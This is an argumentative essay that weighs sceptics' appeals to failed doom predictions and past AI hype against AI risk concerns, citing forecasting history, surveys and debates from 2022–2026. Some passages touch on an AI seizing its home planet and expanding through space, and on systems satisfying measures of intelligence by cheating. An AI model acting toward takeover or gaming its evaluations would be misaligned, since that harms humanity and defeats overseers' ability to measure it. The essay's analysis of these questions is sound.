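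algon33 thinks this is typical. People warned that machines would put textile workers out of work, and they did. Socrates argued that books would weaken people's memories, and few people now recite epic poems from memory. algon33 also blames television and the internet for destroying people's ability to read complex works, though without offering evidence. The essay still concludes that books, looms and coffee houses were worth having. The people who warned about them had seen real losses coming, but had exaggerated them and missed the benefits.

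If that is the pattern, it suggests that the people raising the alarm about AI have noticed something real, but that the result will fall short of extinction. That counts against the most extreme warnings, but it doesn't support the claim that there is nothing to worry about. Cheap shirts in 1910 would have been little comfort to a weaver in 1810, and the people who lose out from AI may also judge the result differently from those who come after them.

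Baldwin was partly right too. In the Second World War, bombers devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo, and Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed around 7% of Europe's population. He points out that the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets, killed about the same share, and that civilisation survived both. Baldwin was therefore wrong that civilisation would be wiped out. But anyone who made no plans for air raids because they believed such forecasts always fail would have made a terrible mistake.

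Other warnings, such as those about nuclear winter, haven't failed yet. Landau-Taylor reports that the public stopped worrying about nuclear winter partly because the models behind it had problems, but mostly because the Cold War ended and the issue dropped out of the news. The bombs still exist, and the public's loss of interest is not evidence of safety. By contrast, the zoologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction clearly failed. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* popularised the theory that overpopulation would cause mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s, but the collapse didn't happen that decade.

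Landau-Taylor complains that the most careful forecasters of doom speak only of possible scenarios, so events never prove them wrong. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential person who expects AI to kill everyone, makes a point of not giving dates. This criticism is fair, because warnings without dates can't build up a record of failures or successes.

### Warnings that people acted on

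A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people heeded the warning. Most warnings are about what will happen if people carry on as they are, so when people change course and avert the disaster, the warning can look foolish afterwards. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complains that people who deny climate change cite the ozone layer and the Y2K bug (a fault in how older computers stored dates) as false alarms, though experts had warned of both and people had worked to prevent the damage.

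Landau-Taylor makes a similar mistake about pollution. He lists it among the predicted disasters that never happened and credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving it. But he also says that engineers had to develop scrubbers and better landfills, that most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments don't usually impose expensive rules on industry unless people have complained about the harm it causes.

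How one scores these cases can make a large difference. Suppose that history contains 20 warnings and no disasters, but that in five cases people took action without which there would have been a disaster. Laplace's rule then gives three different estimates for the next warning:

| Treatment of the five cases | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failed warnings | 1/22, or about 4.5% |
| Leave them out | 1/17, or about 6% |
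| Count them as correct about what would have happened | 6/22, or about 27% |

The 4.5% is an estimate of how often disaster follows a warning when people respond as they have in the past, which is useful to a bystander placing a bet. A government deciding whether to respond at all needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. The 27% is a better guide to that, so a sceptic is wrong to use the 4.5% to argue for doing nothing.

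The sceptic's advice to ignore warnings can be self-defeating. If predictions of doom fail partly because people act on them, persuading everyone to ignore them removes one reason they fail. A person can still predict without contradiction that AI will be fine because engineers and governments will take the danger seriously, but that person shouldn't discourage engineers and governments from doing so.

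Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim to have prevented it. That claim needs evidence, ideally a comparison with people who did nothing. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten remembers expecting serious damage from Y2K because roughly half of small businesses had made no preparations. Even those businesses had no serious damage. That looks like a false alarm, although a third reader suggests that they may have used standard software whose makers had already repaired it. The evidence that action prevented disaster is better for ozone, since chemists understood how the chemicals destroyed it.

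### The reference class problem

It can be difficult to choose which past cases to count, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The couple faced a mild version of it when they had to choose between all the kitchens on the street and only those their own builder had fitted, but for AI the possible classes hardly resemble one another.

The forum post *Memetic Judo #1* adds another reference class to those Alexander suggested in his reply to Cowen. Because most doomsday predictions have come from religion, the post includes Will Petillo's list of warnings that many relevant experts supported. Petillo judges that the fear of overpopulation was false, but that nuclear war, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer were real threats that people wholly or mostly averted.

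| Class | Record |
|---|---|
| Major inventions since farming | none of about a hundred killed everyone |
| Popular predictions in Landau-Taylor's history that technology would end civilisation | none of seven has come true |
| Warnings with expert support, in Petillo's list | one false, three real but averted |
| More intelligent successor species, by Alexander's count | all of about a dozen replaced their predecessors |

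Petillo's list has the same weakness as the sceptics' examples. It contains only four cases, which he admits he recalled from memory. He also concludes that such warnings usually describe real threats to human existence, which is more than his cases show. Losing the ozone layer would have been very harmful, but it would not necessarily have killed everyone.

Landau-Taylor's seven cases are closer to the warnings about AI than coffee is, but seven is a small number. If all of them count as failures, Laplace's rule gives the next such prediction a 1/9 chance of being right, or about 11%. That is no lower than the "more than 10%" that Evan Hubinger gave for AI killing everyone. The rule starts at 50% before any cases are counted, which seems absurdly high for the end of civilisation. But a sceptic who starts at 1% instead is relying mostly on that prior, since seven failures can't lower it much.

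The sceptic can lengthen the list of failed predictions by adding fears about coffee, looms and bicycles, but each addition makes the list less relevant because almost nobody thought that bicycles would end civilisation.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed the many different things that people call the outside view. He had once urged everyone to use it more, but now thought that the term had come to mean too much and was easy to abuse. He recommended replacing it with more precise words. The coffee argument illustrates the problem. It is an analogy, since it has one case and no frequency, but it sounds like a base rate. An analogy is useful only if the two things are alike in the ways that matter.

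To find out which similarities to AI matter, one can ask why each earlier warning failed. Nobody built a cobalt bomb, and according to Landau-Taylor the weather would have spread its fallout too unevenly to cover the planet. Food became more abundant as the population grew. Pollution did visible damage while there was still time to clean it up. Someone who thinks pollution is the best guide to AI therefore has to argue that AI will also cause visible damage early and that people will be able to repair it. This is an inside-view argument because it depends on details about AI.

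Andreessen argues that every major technology has led to more jobs at higher wages, and that people who say "this time is different" have always been wrong. In the past, though, workers could move to tasks that the new machines couldn't do. He predicts that if machines took over all existing work, prices would collapse and new industries would hire people and AI as fast as they could. If AI then took those jobs too, "[t]he cycle would repeat." Past technologies give little support for this prediction, because none of them could do both the old jobs and the new ones.

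### Extinctions that nobody could record

If a technology had wiped out humanity as predicted, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who checks past predictions of human extinction will therefore find that they all failed, however dangerous the world has been. *Memetic Judo #1* calls this survivorship bias.

The survivorship excuse covers only predictions of extinction. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s and could have written about them, so the excuse doesn't apply to his failed prediction.

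Some writers go further and argue that because we could only ever have observed our own survival, it tells us nothing about the danger. They call the hidden part of history an "anthropic shadow". Philosophers often test this idea with a prisoner who is still alive after fifty expert marksmen in a firing squad have all fired. He could not have observed anything else, but he still has an excellent reason to think that they missed on purpose, because he would almost certainly be dead if they had been trying to hit him. Our survival likewise seems to be evidence that the risks we faced were low. One can object that the comparison isn't perfect, because the prisoner was there before the shots, while nobody was waiting at the start of human history to see how it would go.

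Even if the anthropic shadow is a mistake and survival does count as evidence, humanity's long survival is very weak evidence about the risk from AI. Humans have been around for about 2,500 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% in every century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 80 billion, so the natural risk must have been far below 1%. But this is evidence only about dangers that existed throughout those centuries, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than one century, and nobody has yet lived with a machine that is better than humans at everything.

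### What the record can support

None of this makes the argument self-undermining. Nobody has compiled a fair list of warnings like those about AI, but if nearly all the warnings on such a list were false, that would support denying the warning about AI, as the 200 warnings did in the earlier example.

Some sceptics add claims that the record of failed predictions can't support. Andreessen calls AI quite possibly the most important thing our civilisation has ever created, probably more important than electricity and microchips. But the more exceptional AI is, the less we can learn about it from the history of ordinary inventions. He could answer that AI will affect the economy in the same way as earlier technologies, but more strongly, so its benefits will be larger. But he concedes that many technologies have also done harm, and by the same reasoning AI's harm should be larger too.

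Andreessen separately argues that AI is mathematics and code, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. If this were true and meant that AI couldn't be dangerous, he wouldn't need the history of panics. The argument has to be judged by evidence about how AI systems behave.

Landau-Taylor weakens his own case. He dismisses the experts' sense that superintelligence is near as a "vibe" and holds that we can't learn when it will come by collecting their predictions. He says that technology becomes more destructive over time, but that we can't infer from this whether to fear an apocalypse in five years or five hundred. Yet he also writes that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation. This is also a judgement about timing, and he supports it no better than he thinks the experts support theirs.

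He could delete the sentence without much loss. His main recommendation is that people should demand a complete argument before they believe a prophecy of doom, which is good advice however far away the danger is. But this is advice about belief, and people regularly take precautions against things they don't believe will happen, as when they buy fire insurance.

### Are we living at a special time?

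A related argument compares the present with the whole of human history. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the writer Freddie deBoer argues that since the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, we should be similarly modest about our place in time. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. If they last another 50,000, a 100-year life covers about 0.03% of the total (deBoer wrote .33%, which Alexander corrected). In his view, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period in history fell within that life, and people tend to overrate their own time because they live in it. deBoer concludes that claims of an imminent AI revolution deserve extreme scepticism.

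The argument doesn't depend on the extra 50,000 years. Including them means forecasting that humanity won't die out soon, which looks like assuming the conclusion. But even if humanity ended this century, a life of 100 years would cover only about 0.04% of its history.

deBoer's view of the industrial age is a more serious difficulty. He argues that the period from about 1830 to about 1970, which brought electricity, sanitation, flight and the germ theory of disease, was immensely more consequential than anything since. Someone in 1830 who had followed his principle would have expected to live in unremarkable times, and so would their children and grandchildren. They would all have been wrong.

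In deBoer's defence, a rule can be right in nearly every century and still fail in one or two. But by his own account, the failures come at the end of the 300,000 years, close to the present, rather than at random. He also allows that extraordinary evidence can overcome the presumption, and an observer in 1830 could have pointed to steam engines and the first railways. So the principle needn't have led anyone who looked at the evidence to rule out the industrial revolution, but their conclusion would have depended mostly on that evidence and very little on the 0.03%. A reader of deBoer's essay compares the principle to reassuring air passengers with the accident rate after a wing has come off.

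A year later, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer wrote that "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make" is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. That is true of tomorrow, but a bet that is very safe for one day can be a bad one over a lifetime. If the chance of no upheaval on any given day is 99.99%, the chance of a hundred years without one is less than 3%.

In the same essay, deBoer asks people to show him a revolution instead of predicting one. He wants changes as plain to see as those made by cars and electric light. That is a reasonable test of whether a revolution has happened, but it works poorly for predicting danger, since by the time a danger is visible it may be too late to prevent it.

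deBoer also describes a future in which chatbots disappoint, investors lose patience and no revolution comes. He calls this story chancy as well as plausible, and reminds readers that the future is hard to predict, so he can't fairly be accused of claiming to know it. The 2024 essay is bolder. In it he wrote that people 25, 50 and even 500 years from now will almost certainly not see the 2020s as a turning point. If history rarely goes the way people expect, as he insists in the later essay, then the expectation that it will stay ordinary deserves some of the same doubt.

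### Measuring history by something other than years

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that years are the wrong thing to count. He first pointed to 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Alexander considers this probably the closest humanity has come to destroying itself. It happened during deBoer's lifetime, which should have been extremely unlikely by deBoer's reasoning.

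Asteroids can strike at any time, so the share of years is the right measure for them. Great playwrights are more likely to appear when more people are alive, and about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. New weapons and inventions depend on technological progress, much of which is recent. Alexander estimates that 15% to 20% of all economic and technological growth took place during deBoer's lifetime, if growth is measured proportionally, so that every doubling counts the same. On this basis he gives a 15% chance that the most important advance so far would fall within that lifetime.

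The economist Robin Hanson defines a "singularity" as a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so Alexander doubles his figure and puts the chance of seeing another in one's lifetime at about 30%. He is less sure about an apocalypse. If one happened tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have been alive for it, but he recognises that this isn't the chance of one happening.

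This is another reference class problem, but the choice is between units of time rather than past cases. Alexander's choice seems better than deBoer's, because technology, rather than the passing of years, causes the changes they are arguing about. His 30% is still very rough, since it rests on two events and one way of measuring progress. He doesn't ask anyone to keep relying on it once they have more specific evidence. He says a baby has only about a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but one who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should ignore that number.

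### The empty sky

Copernican reasoning can also use astronomical evidence. In *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, Shmi (2026) admits to having no good model of how AI works and asks what we should see if AI takeovers were common. An AI that seized its home planet would presumably keep growing until it used the energy of whole stars, changing them in ways astronomers could detect. If humanity is typical, this should have happened in many other places, but astronomers haven't seen it anywhere. Shmi infers that unless we are unique, something stops the growth before it reaches that scale.

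The argument proves less than the title suggests. As one commenter points out, a civilisation that had survived the invention of AI could also have spread through space, and nobody has seen one either. The lack of sightings is therefore not evidence for survival over extinction. Technological civilisations may simply be extremely rare, in which case humanity is not typical and the argument's first premise is false. Another commenter adds that astronomers have searched only a small fraction of the galaxy's stars for signs of technology.

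Shmi also accepts that growth might end in self-annihilation, and calls this a good reason to worry. Shmi means to reassure readers only about an AI that kills everyone and then keeps expanding, and thinks it unlikely that an AI would destroy humanity and then stop before it became visible from another star. But by Shmi's own estimate, humanity's energy use would have to grow at least a thousandfold, and perhaps ten-trillionfold, to be visible at that distance. An AI could hit a limit anywhere in that range, long after it had become powerful enough to kill everyone on Earth.

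## "AI has always been overhyped"

Capability sceptics also argue from past failures. AI's promoters have promised thinking machines since the 1950s and never delivered them on time, so the sceptics conclude that today's promises will probably fail too. The argument applies to fears as well as hopes, since a machine too limited to cure diseases is presumably too limited to wipe out humanity.

deBoer uses it mainly against the hopes. All that AI enthusiasts can say, he writes, is that they are right where the extravagant futurists of the past were wrong. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, turns it on the fears as well. In early 2026 he accused people who warn that human-level AI is near of swallowing the companies' hype and helping to sell it to governments.

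Broken promises about AI are better evidence for the sceptic than old fears about coffee, because they concern AI itself. How strong this evidence is depends on who made the promises, how many were broken, and what the sceptic infers from them.

### Promises and winters

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. It was published in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the main passages. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology, he said,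 would by then take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. By September 2026 a computer had clearly produced an important proof, though people can argue about which one was the first. That month OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The podcaster Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that this took 88 hours.

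Simon never apologised for his predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology", said he would make them again for the same reasons, and added, "Some people never seem to learn."

Herbert Simon's most quoted prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original sources and dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He was wrong about what machines could do by 1980, but he wasn't predicting that they would replace everybody.

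The mathematician I. J. Good expected machines to start designing better machines and set off an explosion in science. In 1962 he guessed this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

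| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer will be chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | happened in 1997 |
| Simon: machines will be capable of any human work | 1960 | 1980 | still false in 2026 |
| Good: machines will improve machines and transform science | 1962 | 1978 | nothing like it by 1978 |
| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | within a generation | not by the 1990s |

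One of the best-known promises may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying this. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that a Stanford robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing at the time with a colleague's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found for this is from 1981.

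Funders eventually lost patience. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of it, and the government stopped funding research on it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence*, for Britain's Science Research Council. He described it as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and conversation, but the British government relied on it when it withdrew support from AI research at all but two universities. American military funding for AI fell at about the same time.

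People call such slumps "AI winters", a term AI researchers coined at a panel in 1984 to warn their colleagues against exaggerating. At the time, there was a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One such program saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Many of the companies then failed to deliver what they had promised, and a second AI winter followed.

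The word "always" is itself an exaggeration. Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed them as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful programs with narrow abilities.

Even in the early years, the famous promises weren't typical of the field. In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would match adult human intelligence, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly said in more than 50.

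### Counting the forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to count predictions rather than rely on anecdotes. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for when a machine would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

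Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, turned out to be false. Of 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 had named a date within five years of their own expected death. The data gave some support to the second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and the 15 predictions that had already failed.

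Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with everyone else was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. Five people, including I. J. Good, were in both groups. Both authors accepted the correction.

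The blog version of Grace's post, AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, includes new figures from Armstrong. He found that 54% of the predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. These figures can't show which group knows best. People who work on general intelligence may be optimistic because of what they have learned, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic.

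The resemblance to failed predictions is also misleading, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of these six failures are ten-year predictions, though only a third of all the predictions were. Short predictions fail first, so a list of failures should contain a larger share of them than the full list. If the two lists look alike, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. A direct comparison is less favorable to the newer forecasters, since predictions from before and after 2000 look much alike.

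A forecast can be reasonable even if its date keeps receding. If AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the date by which it had a 50% chance of arriving would always be about twenty years away, however long people had already waited.

The sample was also unrepresentative. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and the people one blogger had interviewed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with surveys of similar people and finds that the surveys give dates roughly a decade later, presumably because people with exciting opinions are more likely to volunteer them. This is a good reason to distrust volunteered dates, but it also means that a history based on them makes the field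 seem to have expected AI sooner than it did.

### What AI would never do

People who said that AI couldn't do things have also been wrong. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers couldn't translate between languages because translation requires intuition, which they can't have. Chatbots now translate routinely. Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four chapters, when he reached a passage that seemed to argue that machines can't learn while admitting that some had learned to play checkers.

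The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was a much better critic. In a 1965 report he mocked the chess programs of the day, which played worse than amateurs, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him, to his opponents' delight. But Dreyfus had been describing existing programs. Muehlhauser, who expected to dislike the report, judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus did invite misunderstanding by writing that things were impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time.

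Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cautious. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. This fairly describes the neural networks behind today's chatbots, although they run as software on ordinary chips. Shannon was right that the methods of 1961 wouldn't be enough, but computers can now do both tasks.

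Some recent claims about what AI can't do have already proved wrong. In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were soon giving the right answer when asked what happens to the object.

In 2025 deBoer wrote that language models "don't reason" and that it doesn't matter what they can do, because his claim is about how they work. If so, no achievement could prove him wrong. But he also says ChatGPT lost at chess to a 1978 games console because it can't reason. If losing at chess is evidence that a system can't reason, then solving the Navier–Stokes problem is evidence that it can.

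Marcus made a more specific claim in the summer of 2025, when he listed about ten weaknesses of language models, from miscounting letters to unreliable planning, and wrote that expecting them all to disappear within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so he may yet be right. In the same list, he wrote that talk of the risks from general intelligence becomes relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists and technologists, and that he saw no evidence of this except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. His condition now holds, at least in parts of mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

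The claim that AI's critics have always been wrong is no better than the claim that AI has always been overhyped. Events can at any time disprove a prediction that AI will never do something, but they can't confirm it until the end of time. So every such prediction that events have settled was wrong, and that would be true even if most of the open ones were right.

Predictions that AI would not reach a milestone have been much more accurate when they included a date. Anyone who said in 1957 that no computer would be chess champion by 1967 was right, as was anyone who said in 1960 that machines wouldn't be able to do all human work by 1980.

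### A fairer count

Boys Who Cried AI is an online archive of 37 forecasts, the earliest from 1958, that have failed or are still open. Grady, in *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, says its purpose is neither ridicule nor vindication. The archive is a useful reference, but like the archive of panics that Andreessen cites, it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

A fair count of AI predictions should use dated claims, chosen before anyone knows how they turned out, and include the opinions of people who wouldn't have volunteered them. Surveys come closest to this. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. Anyone can score the researchers' predictions as the predicted dates pass.

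Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did this for an earlier set of answers, in which experts estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching various milestones, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six. Twelve milestones are too few to settle much, but the errors show no sign of constant hype.

Careful forecasts can also be too late. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the computing power of the brain to estimate that AI able to transform the world would probably arrive around the 2050s. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that this was much too late because the only available study of how fast algorithms improve had badly underestimated the rate. One reader suspects that Cotra, perhaps unconsciously, chose a date that sounded respectable, but Alexander looked into this and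 came to doubt it. Such AI hasn't arrived yet, so his claim that the date is too late is also a forecast.

### Late, stalled or harmless

The history does support the claim that promoters' announcements are weak evidence. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of saying that human-level AI is three years away if that is true, and a 60% chance of saying so if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the announcement should raise a listener's estimate from 10% to only about 14%. This conclusion involves no forecast about AI, so it doesn't undermine itself. It applies only to promises, since mathematicians can check OpenAI's proofs even if they ignore everything the company says about the future.

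Weak announcements don't support the forecast that AI will stall. Discounting them returns the listener to 10%, not to zero. The sceptic can fairly add that near-term deadlines have usually passed without result, which is a reason to bet against the next one. As with the 200 failed warnings, this argument doesn't undermine itself, because the sceptic's own forecast isn't in the class it discounts. But a missed deadline doesn't show that progress has stalled, since chess programs missed Simon's by thirty years and were improving for most of that time.

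A sceptic also needs an argument about AI itself, and the forum post *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* gives one. It notes that some people who now predict early dates have been wrong before, but it also argues that general intelligence will require fundamental scientific breakthroughs, that these could easily take decades, and that there is no evidence they are close. This second argument would be just as strong if Simon had never made a prediction.

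But it is hard to predict when a breakthrough will come, or to rule one out. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is progress from steady work and money, from insight, which hardly anyone can schedule. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In 2012 they thought a solution probably wasn't imminent because the problem had been open for so long. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. That was fourteen years later, so they weren't wrong, but their remark would have been a poor reason to rule out a proof in 2026.

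A sceptic might also expect a third AI winter, since the earlier ones came when funders withdrew. A reader put this to Alexander, who replied that if investors panicked, Google could hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply, which would delay progress by perhaps a year or two. Another reader objected that a crash would also stop companies from building new chip factories, so the supply of computing power would stop accelerating. Alexander admitted that he hadn't thought about the economics very much. This is the right dispute to have because it is about what would cause progress to stall.

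Missed deadlines also don't show that human-level AI will never come. Suppose that in 1957 someone gave a 50% chance that it was impossible, and otherwise thought it equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten decades, at 5% each. Five decades pass without it. The remaining possibilities originally added up to 75%, so the chance that it is impossible rises to 50/75, or about 67%. But the chance that it arrives in the next decade also rises, from 5% to 5/75, or about 6.7%. This person should now be more doubtful that human-level AI will ever come, but also slightly more prepared for it to come soon.

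To conclude that the dangers are unreal, a sceptic would also have to show that AI will stall before it becomes dangerous, and systems can do harm well short of human level. Marcus doesn't draw that conclusion. He thinks governments have started using unreliable AI in war partly because they believed the hype, and that this could kill thousands or even millions of people. He also worries that after so many false alarms nobody will listen when general intelligence does arrive, and he says that even ten or twenty years isn't long to prepare. Most of the researchers polled in 1972 also expected a long wait. Yet of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, only about half called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

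### Patel and Erdil

People can use evidence about present systems to argue that AI will stall or that it won't. Two people used such evidence in November 2026 and arrived at very different dates.

Patel used to be fairly cautious about AI progress. In June 2025 he published the essay "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner" on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still called himself "moderately bearish" about the short term. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

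Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He thinks AI research will go the same way because its results are easy to check. A laboratory can measure whether a new training method produces a better model, even if nobody understands why. Once AI can do this work as well as the best people, he expects a single year to bring as much progress as the period between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

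He also cites evidence that the process has begun. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that AI is helping a good deal with some of the work, but not whether it will speed up the rest as quickly.

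*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) concedes that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit Patel's videos. One critic, Cindy Wu, argues that the hard part of AI research is finding measures of intelligence that a system can't satisfy by cheating. Patel answers that good ones exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Whether Simon was wrong in 1957 has no bearing on Patel's forecast, which depends heavily on whether he is right about these measures.

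Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence soon (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off an explosion in its own progress within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves enormously with a fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data, as a sudden explosion would require. He also thinks the evidence so far is too thin to justify much confidence that one will happen. These are reasons for longer timelines, and they don't rely on the history of hype either. But even a 10% chance of something so drastic is large, and both men agreed that the world needs a plan for it.

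Both also made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated by the end of that year, though he says it may take until 2028 or 2029.

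## Distrusting some forecasters while relying on others

Erdil and Kokotajlo both know a great deal about AI and still disagree widely about what it will do in the next three years. Listeners who can't judge the arguments have to decide whom to trust, and they often choose a whole group. B might say that we can ignore AI experts' warnings because AI experts are bad at forecasting, and that superforecasters, who have a proven record, give AI only a 0.38% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. A might say that superforecasters don't understand the technology, so we should listen to the AI experts, who put the chance at 3%.

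A person can trust one group of forecasters and distrust another without contradicting themselves. Suppose a woman ignores her brother's racing tips because he loses money every year, but follows her neighbour's because he usually wins. Her reason for distrusting her brother doesn't apply to her neighbour. If she ignored her brother because she believed nobody can predict a horse race, she would have to ignore her neighbour too.

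B can likewise say that AI experts have a poor record and still rely on superforecasters, if superforecasters have a better record on questions like this one. But B can't say that nobody can foresee the year 2100 and then quote a superforecaster's figure for 2100.

One way to check whether B relies on superforecasters is to imagine that they raised their estimate of the risk to 10%. If B would stop trusting them rather than start to worry, then B believes the low figure for some other reason, and the superforecasters' record adds nothing to the argument.

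Preferring one group of forecasters doesn't reduce the other group's weight to zero. Someone who gives superforecasters four times as much weight as AI experts should put the risk at 0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 0.9%, which is more than twice the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### The tournament of 2022

Both figures are medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Over four stages they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them, with prizes for good written explanations. "Extinction" included any fall in the world population below 5,000. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a lesser catastrophe, killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period,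 and the AI experts gave a 12% chance.

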